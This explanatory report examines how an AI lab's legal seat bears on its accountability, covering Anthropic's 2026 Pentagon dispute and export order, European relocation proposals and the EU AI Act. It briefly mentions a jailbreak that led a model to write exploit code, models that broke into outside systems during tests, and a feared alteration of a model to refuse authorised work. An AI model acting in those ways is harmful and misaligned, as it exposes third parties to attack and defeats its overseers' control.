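# Does an AI lab's legal seat affect its accountability to the governments where it operates?

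## What is a company's legal seat, and what does it mean to be accountable to a government?

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sell to customers all over the world, but most of them are incorporated in the United States. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both Delaware companies run from San Francisco. In 2026 the US government used its power over Anthropic, and some European politicians and campaigners responded that such a lab should move its legal headquarters to the European Union. Whether moving would make a lab more accountable to European governments, or less accountable to the American one, depends on how much of a government's power over a company comes from the company's registration. Much of it comes from the company having customers, offices, staff, bank accounts, data centres and the like in the government's territory.

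### The parts of a company

A company's legal seat, also called its legal headquarters, is the place where it is registered as a company, even if nobody works there. The seat usually determines which company law governs the firm's internal affairs, such as how shareholders elect directors, what duties directors owe and to whom, and how the firm can merge or dissolve.

Fernlab, Inc., an invented lab, is registered in Delaware, and its board and chief executive work in San Francisco. It owns a company in Dublin, Fernlab Ireland Ltd, and has paying customers in Germany but no office there. Fernlab's legal seat is Delaware, even if its only presence there is a hired agent who accepts legal papers. Its central administration, where its leaders make the top decisions, is in San Francisco. An American court would put its principal place of business there too, because the US Supreme Court held in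 *Hertz v. Friend* (2010) that this means a corporation's "nerve center", from which its officers direct and coordinate its activities. EU law lists central administration and principal place of business separately, so the two can be in different countries if a company's board meets in one and most of its business takes place in another.

Such splits are ordinary. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the lab xAI, lists a head office in Starbase, Texas, and a separate registered address, a suite in Austin, in its *有価証券届出書の訂正届出書* (2026), an amended securities registration for Japan. Both are in Texas, so the difference matters little. Fernlab's split crosses a state line, and would cross an ocean if the company reincorporated in Europe.

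Fernlab Ireland is a subsidiary, meaning a company that another company, its parent, controls, normally through a majority of the votes or the right to appoint the board. In law the two are separate persons. The Irish company has its own legal seat, its own directors, its own property and its own debts, and a creditor of one can't as a rule collect from the other. (There are exceptions. EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiary as a single business and makes the parent pay.)

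An establishment is a looser concept than a legal seat. In EU law, it means a stable presence through which a company carries on real activity, whatever the legal form of that presence. Fernlab's staffed subsidiary in Dublin would count, and so would a sales office in Berlin that isn't a separate company. Having customers in Germany would not be enough on its own. When a group has several establishments, some EU laws give the country of the main one the lead in supervision.

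OpenAI is organised much like Fernlab. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, individuals in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) contract with OpenAI Ireland Ltd, whose registered office is in Dublin. People in the United Kingdom contract with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company with a San Francisco address. The terms give all of these users the law of the place where they live and let them sue in their local courts, even though the British users' contract is with an American company. For people who use the same service for business, OpenAI chose California law and the courts of San Francisco, although neither company has its legal seat in California.

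A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its legal seat. A host government is the government of any other country where the company operates or sells. Fernlab, Inc.'s home government is the U.S. government, since the federal government treats a company registered in any of the fifty states as American. The German and Irish governments are host governments to Fernlab, Inc., and the Irish government is also the home government of Fernlab Ireland.

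### Where the leading labs have their seats

For real labs, the parent is the hardest item to fill in, because one organization can control a lab while another owns more of it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when OpenAI Group PBC restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of it and Microsoft held roughly 27%. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.) But the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, so the Foundation, not Microsoft, is the parent.

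Anthropic has no parent company in the usual sense. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes a trust of financially disinterested trustees that generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders was to receive 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The offering closed on 20 November and covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Under this arrangement, the buyers of those shares cannot outvote the founders.

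SpaceX bought X.AI Holdings Corp. on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI's ultimate parent is therefore SpaceX, a Texas corporation, which expected Elon Musk to hold about 82% of its votes after its share offering.

| Lab | Legal seat | Place of management | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | Delaware | San Francisco, California | OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit |
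| Anthropic (Anthropic, PBC) | Delaware | San Francisco, California | None |
| xAI | Nevada, at its founding in 2023 | Starbase, Texas (SpaceX's head office) | SpaceX, a Texas corporation |
| Google DeepMind (DeepMind Technologies Ltd) | England | London | Alphabet Inc., a Delaware corporation run from California |
| Meta (Meta Platforms, Inc.) | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | None |
| Mistral AI | France | Paris | None |
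| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou | No listed parent; its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it |

Company documents support the entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The other entries, including xAI's own registration, are based on what is commonly reported and may be out of date, since companies sometimes re-register. Five of the seven labs have an American entity at the top. Google DeepMind has its legal seat outside the United States but has an American owner. A proposal to move "the lab" to Europe therefore has to specify which company would move. Creating a European subsidiary under a Delaware parent would leave the parent's legal seat in the United States.

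### Three powers of a state

International lawyers divide a state's power over a company into the power to make rules for it (jurisdiction to prescribe), try it in court (jurisdiction to adjudicate), and enforce decisions against it (jurisdiction to enforce). A state can easily have one of these powers and lack another, and much of the confusion about what a legal seat does comes from treating them as one.

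Of a state's powers over a company, the power to make rules reaches furthest. A state may regulate conduct on its territory and the conduct of its own nationals anywhere, and a company's nationality normally follows its legal seat. Many states also regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, although how far they may do so has long been disputed. Germany can therefore make rules for the chatbot that Fernlab offers to Germans, even if every engineer and every server is in America. The United States can make rules for what Fernlab does in Germany, because Fernlab is an American company. Lawyers call a law extraterritorial when it applies to companies or conduct outside the state that made it. Two states can regulate the same act, even in contradictory ways.

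Courts need a closer connection. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can sue a corporation over any claim, wherever it arose, only in a state where the corporation is "at home", which normally means the state where it is registered and the state of its principal place of business. In other states, the claim has to arise from something the corporation did there. European rules are broadly similar. A German subscriber could probably sue Fernlab in Germany over the subscription, but a German court would have no ground to hear Fernlab's dispute with an engineer in California. A company can also agree to a court's jurisdiction, as OpenAI did in its European terms.

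Enforcement means action by officials, such as freezing an account, searching an office or switching off a server. Territory is almost the only legal basis for a state to take such action. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case (1927) that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

Suppose a German regulator fines Fernlab €10 million under a valid German law, a German court upholds the fine, and Fernlab doesn't pay. German officials can seize what Fernlab has in Germany, which may be little more than the money its German customers owe it. The furniture in the Dublin office belongs to a different company. Most of Fernlab's money is in California, and courts commonly refuse to collect another country's fines. So Germany may still collect little of the fine, even with a valid law and a court judgment.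 It could try to keep Fernlab out of the German market, but that power comes from the market and would be the same wherever Fernlab had its seat.

Borders also limit a government's power to compel disclosure of information. OpenAI (2024) explained in its policy on law enforcement requests that its Irish subsidiary "may" disclose user data in response to legal process from outside Ireland, provided that the request would bind a company in the requesting country and that disclosure is consistent with Irish and EU law. The word "may" leaves the company a choice. To compel disclosure, a foreign authority has to ask Ireland to use its own power, through intergovernmental channels such as mutual legal assistance treaties.

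The territorial limit applies to where officials act, so their orders can still have effects abroad. An American court can order Fernlab's executives in San Francisco to make the Dublin subsidiary do something, and can punish them if they refuse. Ireland may object, but no American official has acted there. The order works because the people who control the subsidiary live within the court's reach. It would work just as well if Fernlab, Inc. had its legal seat in Luxembourg and its executives were still in San Francisco.

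Although Fernlab has only an agent with a letterbox in Delaware, the state can act on the company as a legal entity. Its courts can remove directors or undo a merger, and the state can revoke the company's charter. Delaware's corporation statute even treats the shares of Delaware corporations as located in Delaware for purposes of title and seizure, wherever the owners live. Delaware therefore has considerable power over who runs the company and whether it continues to exist, but no direct power over the data centres.

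### What accountability consists of

A company is accountable to a government when it must give that government information, justify its conduct to it, and bear the orders or sanctions it imposes. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a similar definition in 2007, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Leverage, by contrast, is a government's practical ability to change what a company does, whether or not any law provides for it. A government that is a lab's largest customer has leverage because it can threaten to buy elsewhere, but the lab may have no duty to explain its conduct to that government. In the story of the unpaid fine, the company is accountable to Germany, but Germany has little leverage over it.

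Delaware and California, for example, both called OpenAI to account over its restructuring, Delaware because the lab had its legal seat there and California because it was present there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI, Inc. was a Delaware nonprofit, and that under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such a nonprofit, in this case "all of humanity". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is based on a state charities law that covers nonprofits from elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California.

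OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after both attorneys general intervened, and Delaware then worked on the replacement for months with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank. In its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across the two agreements.

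The agreement with California contains all the parts of accountability:

- To inform: OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice, with all material facts, before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the business, a change of its mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- To justify: members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the business every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts to review a notified transaction and send OpenAI the bill.
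- To bear orders: both sides accept the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes, and the attorney general agreed not to object only on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete.

So a state other than the company's legal seat obtained duties at least as detailed as those announced by Delaware, its seat. Delaware's listed terms included advance notice of significant governance changes but not regular meetings. This suggests that accountability does not come only from the seat, though the evidence is from one unusual company. Both attorneys general relied on charity law. Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, so neither state has an obvious way to use charity law to obtain similar duties from it.

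Selling shares can also create duties to inform. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but it drew up its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) under the EU's Prospectus Regulation because it wanted to offer shares to the European public, and it also filed in Japan. These duties exist to benefit investors, and a prospectus is a poor way to find out whether a model is safe, but they bind a company even if it has no seat in the EU or Japan.

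The effect of the legal seat is clearer in the content of OpenAI's promises. The most important concession, according to Not For Private Gain, is that the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. Both attorneys general obtained this concession, but it takes effect through the company's certificate of incorporation, which is governed by Delaware law. Even the promise to keep the headquarters in California is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give notice of a move but does not expressly give California the right to forbid one.

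## Who has proposed moving an AI lab's seat to the EU, and why?

In 2026, three Europeans proposed that Anthropic come to the EU: Matthias Mieves, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament; Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation; and Daniel Kugler, a brand strategist who started an online petition. Kugler asked most directly for a legal headquarters. All three were reacting to two separate actions by the US government, which acted first as a dissatisfied customer and then as a regulator.

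### The Pentagon dispute and the German proposal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the department's systems. President Trump told all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's services.

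The designation was narrower than it sounded in the announcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. A consultancy with a Pentagon contract could still use Claude for its other clients.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal provisions. In August a federal judge in California found one designation illegal, ruling that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would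 not do work the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

In March, two weeks into the dispute, Mieves wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, suggesting that they offer Anthropic a new base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, assemble European investors (including public pension funds), and guarantee a future partnership with the company. His reason was that Anthropic's refusal fitted European law's concern for the individual. He conceded to the German broadcaster DW (*AI*, 2026) that the plan would probably not work, and said he had proposed it because Europe needed to think bigger. Daniel Abbou, who heads a German AI industry association, liked the idea but found it unrealistic for a company so tied to American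 investors and cloud providers. He preferred a European research lab run in collaboration with Anthropic, which would not require the company to move its seat.

A "base" in Berlin could mean a legal seat, a central administration or just a large office, and the three proposals don't specify which. None of the proposals would have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon's decision. A government can stop buying from a foreign supplier at least as easily as from a domestic one. According to DW, the Pentagon had never before applied the designation it gave Anthropic to an American firm, so a European Anthropic would have been a more usual target.

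The British government was also preparing proposals for Anthropic, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Reuters in April. They ranged from a bigger London office to a dual stock listing, in which a company's shares trade on exchanges in two countries. Neither would change Anthropic's legal seat.

### The June order

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

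Anthropic received an export control directive on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. (An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or foreign persons.) Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed to the news agency that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

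The order therefore covered a French engineer living in Texas but not an American living in Paris. Anthropic could not reliably tell such users apart in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company therefore disputed the danger as well as the procedure, but it complied.

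European officials mostly objected to being treated as a threat. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026), and called for cooperation on powerful models. The Commission also held talks with Washington about restoring access.

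On 26 June the US government relaxed the order and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

Anthropic made four commitments in its announcement. Before broadly releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will let government partners test the model and its safeguards. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will provide staff and significant computing capacity for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

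Anthropic presented these as a continuation of nearly two years of collaboration. But in a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company fell short, which makes the commitments hard to call voluntary. Together, the commitments and the threat give the US government information, a chance to test models, and a sanction, which are most of what accountability requires. Anthropic announced no matching commitments to European governments, though their citizens had lost access too.

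### Austria's letter

Pröll's letter to Virkkunen became public on 28 June, two days before the controls ended. He asked her to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", and offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He didn't say how it could be done.

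The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) pointed out that Pröll's phrase could mean a European subsidiary, an arrangement for keeping data in Europe, a shareholding or something looser. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* read it as a plan to move the headquarters. Anthropic already had a subsidiary in Ireland, and European investors could buy shares in a Delaware company. Only moving the headquarters would require a change of seat, and the published quotations don't commit Pröll to that.

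### Kugler's petition

Kugler's petition came between the order and Pröll's letter, and it makes the case for the seat more plainly than either politician did. It had little public support at that point: a copy of the page stored on 19 June 2026 shows 22 signatures. Kugler (2026), in *Invite Anthropic to relocate legal headquarters to Europe*, asked Anthropic to establish a legal headquarters in the EU while keeping its existing presence in the United States. He wanted the question discussed before October, when he thought Anthropic's planned share offering would make a move much harder. From a European seat he expected three results:

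1. European law would apply.
2. European institutions would have standing.
3. Decisions that affect European consumers and businesses would be made on European soil.

His account is partly wrong. He wrote that on 13 June the government gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to cut off every user outside the United States. Anthropic wrote that the directive came on 12 June and took effect immediately, and the order restricted access by nationality, not location. (The letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. Brussels time, so many Europeans probably first noticed the outage on the 13th.) The Next Web made the same mistake about location. Americans lost the models too, so an American seat didn't secure access even for the home government's own citizens.

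Kugler also wrote that Anthropic had refused a $200 million defence contract, but it had signed one the previous July and refused only to give up its two exceptions. He believed that a trust could override Anthropic's board, but the trust's power is to elect most of the directors, which is a slower kind of control.

#### "European law would apply"

Kugler complained that American law governs the contracts on which European customers depend. This is incorrect for Anthropic's direct customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom contracts with Anthropic Ireland, Limited. Irish law governs the contract, a single arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes, and the Irish courts hear whatever doesn't go to arbitration. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) already named the Irish company as the contracting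 party for individual users. Contrary to the petition, Anthropic therefore has a European legal address, although its parent company doesn't.

Irish law was of little use to these customers in June. The commercial terms let Anthropic suspend the service if it reasonably believes that applicable law prohibits providing it, and they exclude liability for customers' losses from a suspension. They also forbid customers to give anyone access where US law prohibits it. If a Munich software firm had built a product on Fable 5 and lost a week's sales, it could have taken Anthropic Ireland to arbitration in Dublin under European law, but it would probably have lost because of these terms. A better contract might have helped the firm get compensation, but Anthropic would not have had to move its seat to offer one.

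Contracts are only part of the law that applies to a company. Kugler himself mentions the EU's AI Act and its data protection law. He objects that neither can stop a foreign government from shutting a service off, not that European law doesn't apply. A European seat would add the company law of the country where Anthropic registered, but the petition doesn't explain how rules on directors and shareholders would have kept Fable 5 running.

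#### "European institutions would have standing"

Kugler seems to use "standing" to mean that European institutions would have a recognised right to be heard, which is broader than the legal sense of a right to bring a case before a court. They had no such right in June. Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the conditions, while the Commission issued statements and talked to Washington.

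A European seat may not have given the Commission a place in those talks. The decision belonged to an American department acting under American law, and the company had the best claim to contest it. A seat in the EU might give European institutions more authority over Anthropic, but that authority would not give them a say in the US government's decisions.

European politicians also found it hard to get answers from Anthropic. On 14 July a committee of the European Parliament held a hearing on American control over access to the most advanced models. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe", as White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. But the Parliament has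 no general power to compel executives to attend, so Anthropic could have sent Greenberg even if it had its seat in the EU.

#### "Decisions would be made on European soil"

This claim confuses the legal seat with the central administration. Anthropic could register a parent company in Amsterdam while its leaders kept making all the decisions in San Francisco, as far as Dutch law allowed. This is a likely outcome of Kugler's proposal, since he wanted the company to keep its American presence. Decisions would move to Europe only if the people who make them moved there or gave real authority to colleagues there.

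Even that would not have moved the June decision to Europe, because officials in Washington issued the order and Anthropic's management chose only how to comply. The petition doesn't discuss whether such an order would bind a company with a European seat, which depends on the reach of American export law.

Kugler wrote that Europe needs data centres, computing capacity, energy and talent as well as the seat, and he called this later step "the consequential one". He argues that the seat should come first because it would make the rest possible, but he doesn't say how.

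### Companies with two headquarters

Kugler named the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, the German software company SAP and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as models for a "dual-headquarter" Anthropic. Each has only one legal headquarters and runs its business from there, ASML in Veldhoven, SAP in Walldorf and Novo Nordisk in Bagsværd. They also have large American subsidiaries and shares that trade both in New York and at home. If that counts as a dual headquarters, Anthropic already has half of it with its Irish company, and could get the other half by listing shares in Europe, without moving anything.

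From 1930 to 2020, the consumer goods company Unilever had two parent companies, the Dutch Unilever N.V. and the British Unilever PLC. Each had its own shareholders and legal seat, but the same people sat on both boards, and agreements between the companies kept their dividends in line so that the group could run as one business. In 2018 Unilever planned to put everything under a Dutch parent but gave up when British shareholders objected. Two years later it merged the Dutch company into the British one, arguing that a single parent would make it easier to buy and spin off businesses. The oil company Shell and the publisher RELX also replaced similar pairs of parents with a single British one, Shell in 2005 and RELX in 2018.

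So the arrangement can last for decades, although these companies eventually found it more trouble than it was worth. It is also the closest match to what Kugler asked for, since it would add a European parent without replacing the American one. But the United States would still be the American parent's home government, so the group would have two home governments, and in a dispute like the one in June both could give orders to the same directors.

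### Three different aims

The proposals mix three aims: ensuring that European customers can keep using a model against the US government's wishes, making the company legally accountable to European authorities, and protecting the company from its own government.

Mieves wrote in March, before any European had lost access, and was mainly offering a home to a company in trouble with Washington. Pröll wrote after the outage and put access first. His letter complained that the EU's single market had been cut off overnight, and it offered the company a lot while asking for little supervision. The Next Web noted that this fits poorly with the EU's usual idea of technological sovereignty, which favours home-grown firms such as France's Mistral. Kugler wanted all three, and began with a complaint about access but proposed a remedy framed as accountability.

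These aims can conflict. A European regulator with real authority over Anthropic could suspend an unsafe model, and a firm in Munich would lose its service, as it did in June. A government that has attracted a company with capital and promises of partnership may also be slow to discipline it. A lab that escaped Washington's control would not automatically come under another government's.

In its statement on the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. That is not quite a request for protection. The company objected to how the government had used its power, and it challenged the Pentagon in American courts. Neither action suggests that it is looking for another home government.

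### How Anthropic and the Commission responded

Anthropic did not answer DW's questions about Mieves's plan before publication, or immediately reply to Reuters about Pröll's. Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly to Pröll by 29 June. At the July hearing, Greenberg said that Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a framework that customers and governments around the world could rely on. He also welcomed the company's talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. White's account of the hearing does not include any answer from him about moving the seat.

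The Commission, meanwhile, was working on access without relocating the labs. Earlier in June it had proposed laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the same hearing that a new EU plan on cybersecurity and AI contained a blueprint for organising access to advanced models, including how to choose trusted users. That approach relies on negotiating with the labs.

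## Does EU law already apply to an AI lab seated in the United States?

Yes, most of it does. The EU's AI Act covers an American lab on the same terms as a French one once the lab offers a model in Europe, and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and defective products work in much the same way. Kugler expected European law to apply to Anthropic if the company took a European seat, but it already applied when he wrote his petition.

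The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It has since sent formal questions to AI companies, and it may soon open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over models that broke into outside systems during tests.

### The AI Act follows the model, not the company

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established or located (*Article 2*). The EU amended much of the Act in July 2026, but law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still contains this rule.

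A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Fernlab, the invented Delaware lab, therefore comes under the Act when it first offers its model to customers in Germany, even if it has no staff or servers in Europe.

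A European seat is neither necessary nor sufficient for the AI Act to apply to a lab's models. If a lab had its legal seat in Munich and sold its model only in Brazil, it would not be placing the model on the EU market, so the Act's duties for model providers would not bind it. It might have other duties, since the Act also covers businesses in the EU that use AI systems.

The Act applies more broadly to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. It covers foreign providers and users of a system if the system's output is used in the EU. An American recruitment firm that uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Munich can come under the Act even if it sells no software in Europe.

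All providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, and providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

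### The authorised representative

One duty does depend on where the provider is established. Before a provider from outside the EU places a general-purpose model on the EU market, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. (Providers of some open-source models are exempt.)

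The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It also keeps a copy available to the authorities for ten years after the model's release, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. The AI Office can send its questions to the representative instead of the provider. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

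A law firm, a specialist company or the lab's own subsidiary can do this job. Fernlab, for example, could appoint Fernlab Ireland. The appointment gives regulators an address in Europe and someone who must answer their letters, but it doesn't move any decisions there. Under the rules for general-purpose models, the Commission can still fine only the provider.

For AI systems, the Act also puts duties on importers and distributors, so that an EU business has some responsibility for a foreign product. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that these roles don't exist for general-purpose models. If Fernlab ignored the Act, the Commission could not hold an importer of the model responsible.

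### What the Commission can demand

Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act set out the Commission's main powers over general-purpose models. The Commission uses these powers through the AI Office. Suppose the AI Office suspects that Fernlab's latest model is better at cyberattacks than the company has admitted.

1. **Information (Article 91).** The AI Office can ask Fernlab for its documentation, its test results and anything else it needs to check whether the company is complying.
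2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require Fernlab to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.

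The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights when it evaluates the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. The Commission can also ask for access at least as deep as the company's own employees have, and it can require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation makes no exception for weights stored in another country.

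But these articles don't let officials search a lab's offices or copy the weights from its servers. They let the Commission order the company to hand things over, which is why it can use them on a company in San Francisco. If Fernlab refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model in Europe.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must provisionally find that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Such an order is the closest European counterpart to the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, but it would require that provisional finding and would affect only the EU market.

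### The fine for a lab with €40 billion in turnover

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. It doesn't have to prove that the model was unsafe.

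Suppose Fernlab has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, of which €6 billion comes from the EU. The calculation is:

$$0.03 \times €40 \text{ billion} = €1.2 \text{ billion}$$

That is more than €15 million, so Fernlab's maximum fine is €1.2 billion, a fifth of its yearly sales in the EU. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory face a fine of 15% of its turnover.

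Fernlab can't lower the maximum fine by booking less of its revenue in Europe, because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover. Moving its legal seat from Delaware to Dublin wouldn't change the €1.2 billion maximum either. The actual fine could be far smaller, since the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

Before fining Fernlab, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Fernlab could then challenge the fine before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and investigative steps can restart that period, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the same regulation, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Collecting the fine could still be difficult if the company has little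 property in the EU.

### Three other EU laws

Several EU laws required foreign businesses to name a representative in the EU before the AI Act did, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (Friedl, 2025). The new Product Liability Directive instead lets injured people claim compensation from a company in the EU if the manufacturer is outside it. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

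| Law | When it reaches a company outside the EU | Whom it holds liable | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there | The company that decides how to use the data, and any company that processes the data for it | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act | The company offers an online intermediary service, such as a platform or search engine, to users in the EU | The service provider, and also its legal representative if it has no establishment in the EU | 6% of worldwide turnover |
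| Product Liability Directive | The company's product is on the EU market | The manufacturer, and also the importer or authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU | None, but compensation has no general cap |

The GDPR applies to every lab with European users. It is less certain that the Digital Services Act applies, because it covers a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot works as an intermediary service, for instance by searching the web. The GDPR is one of the laws under which a lab's main establishment affects which authority supervises it, but a foreign parent can have its main establishment in Ireland without moving its seat.

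The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses, so the directive would not have helped the Munich software firm that lost a week's sales when Fable 5 went offline.

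If Fernlab's chatbot were defective and destroyed a German user's family photographs, the user could sue Fernlab, Inc. as the manufacturer. The user could probably also sue Fernlab Ireland, if that company had imported the product into the EU market. If Fernlab, Inc. were a European company, there would be no importer to sue. A foreign seat therefore gives the injured person an extra defendant, although a small subsidiary may not have much money.

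### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office mostly relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses the rules with companies and asks for clarification. These talks continue, and WSGR describes them as the office's preferred first step.

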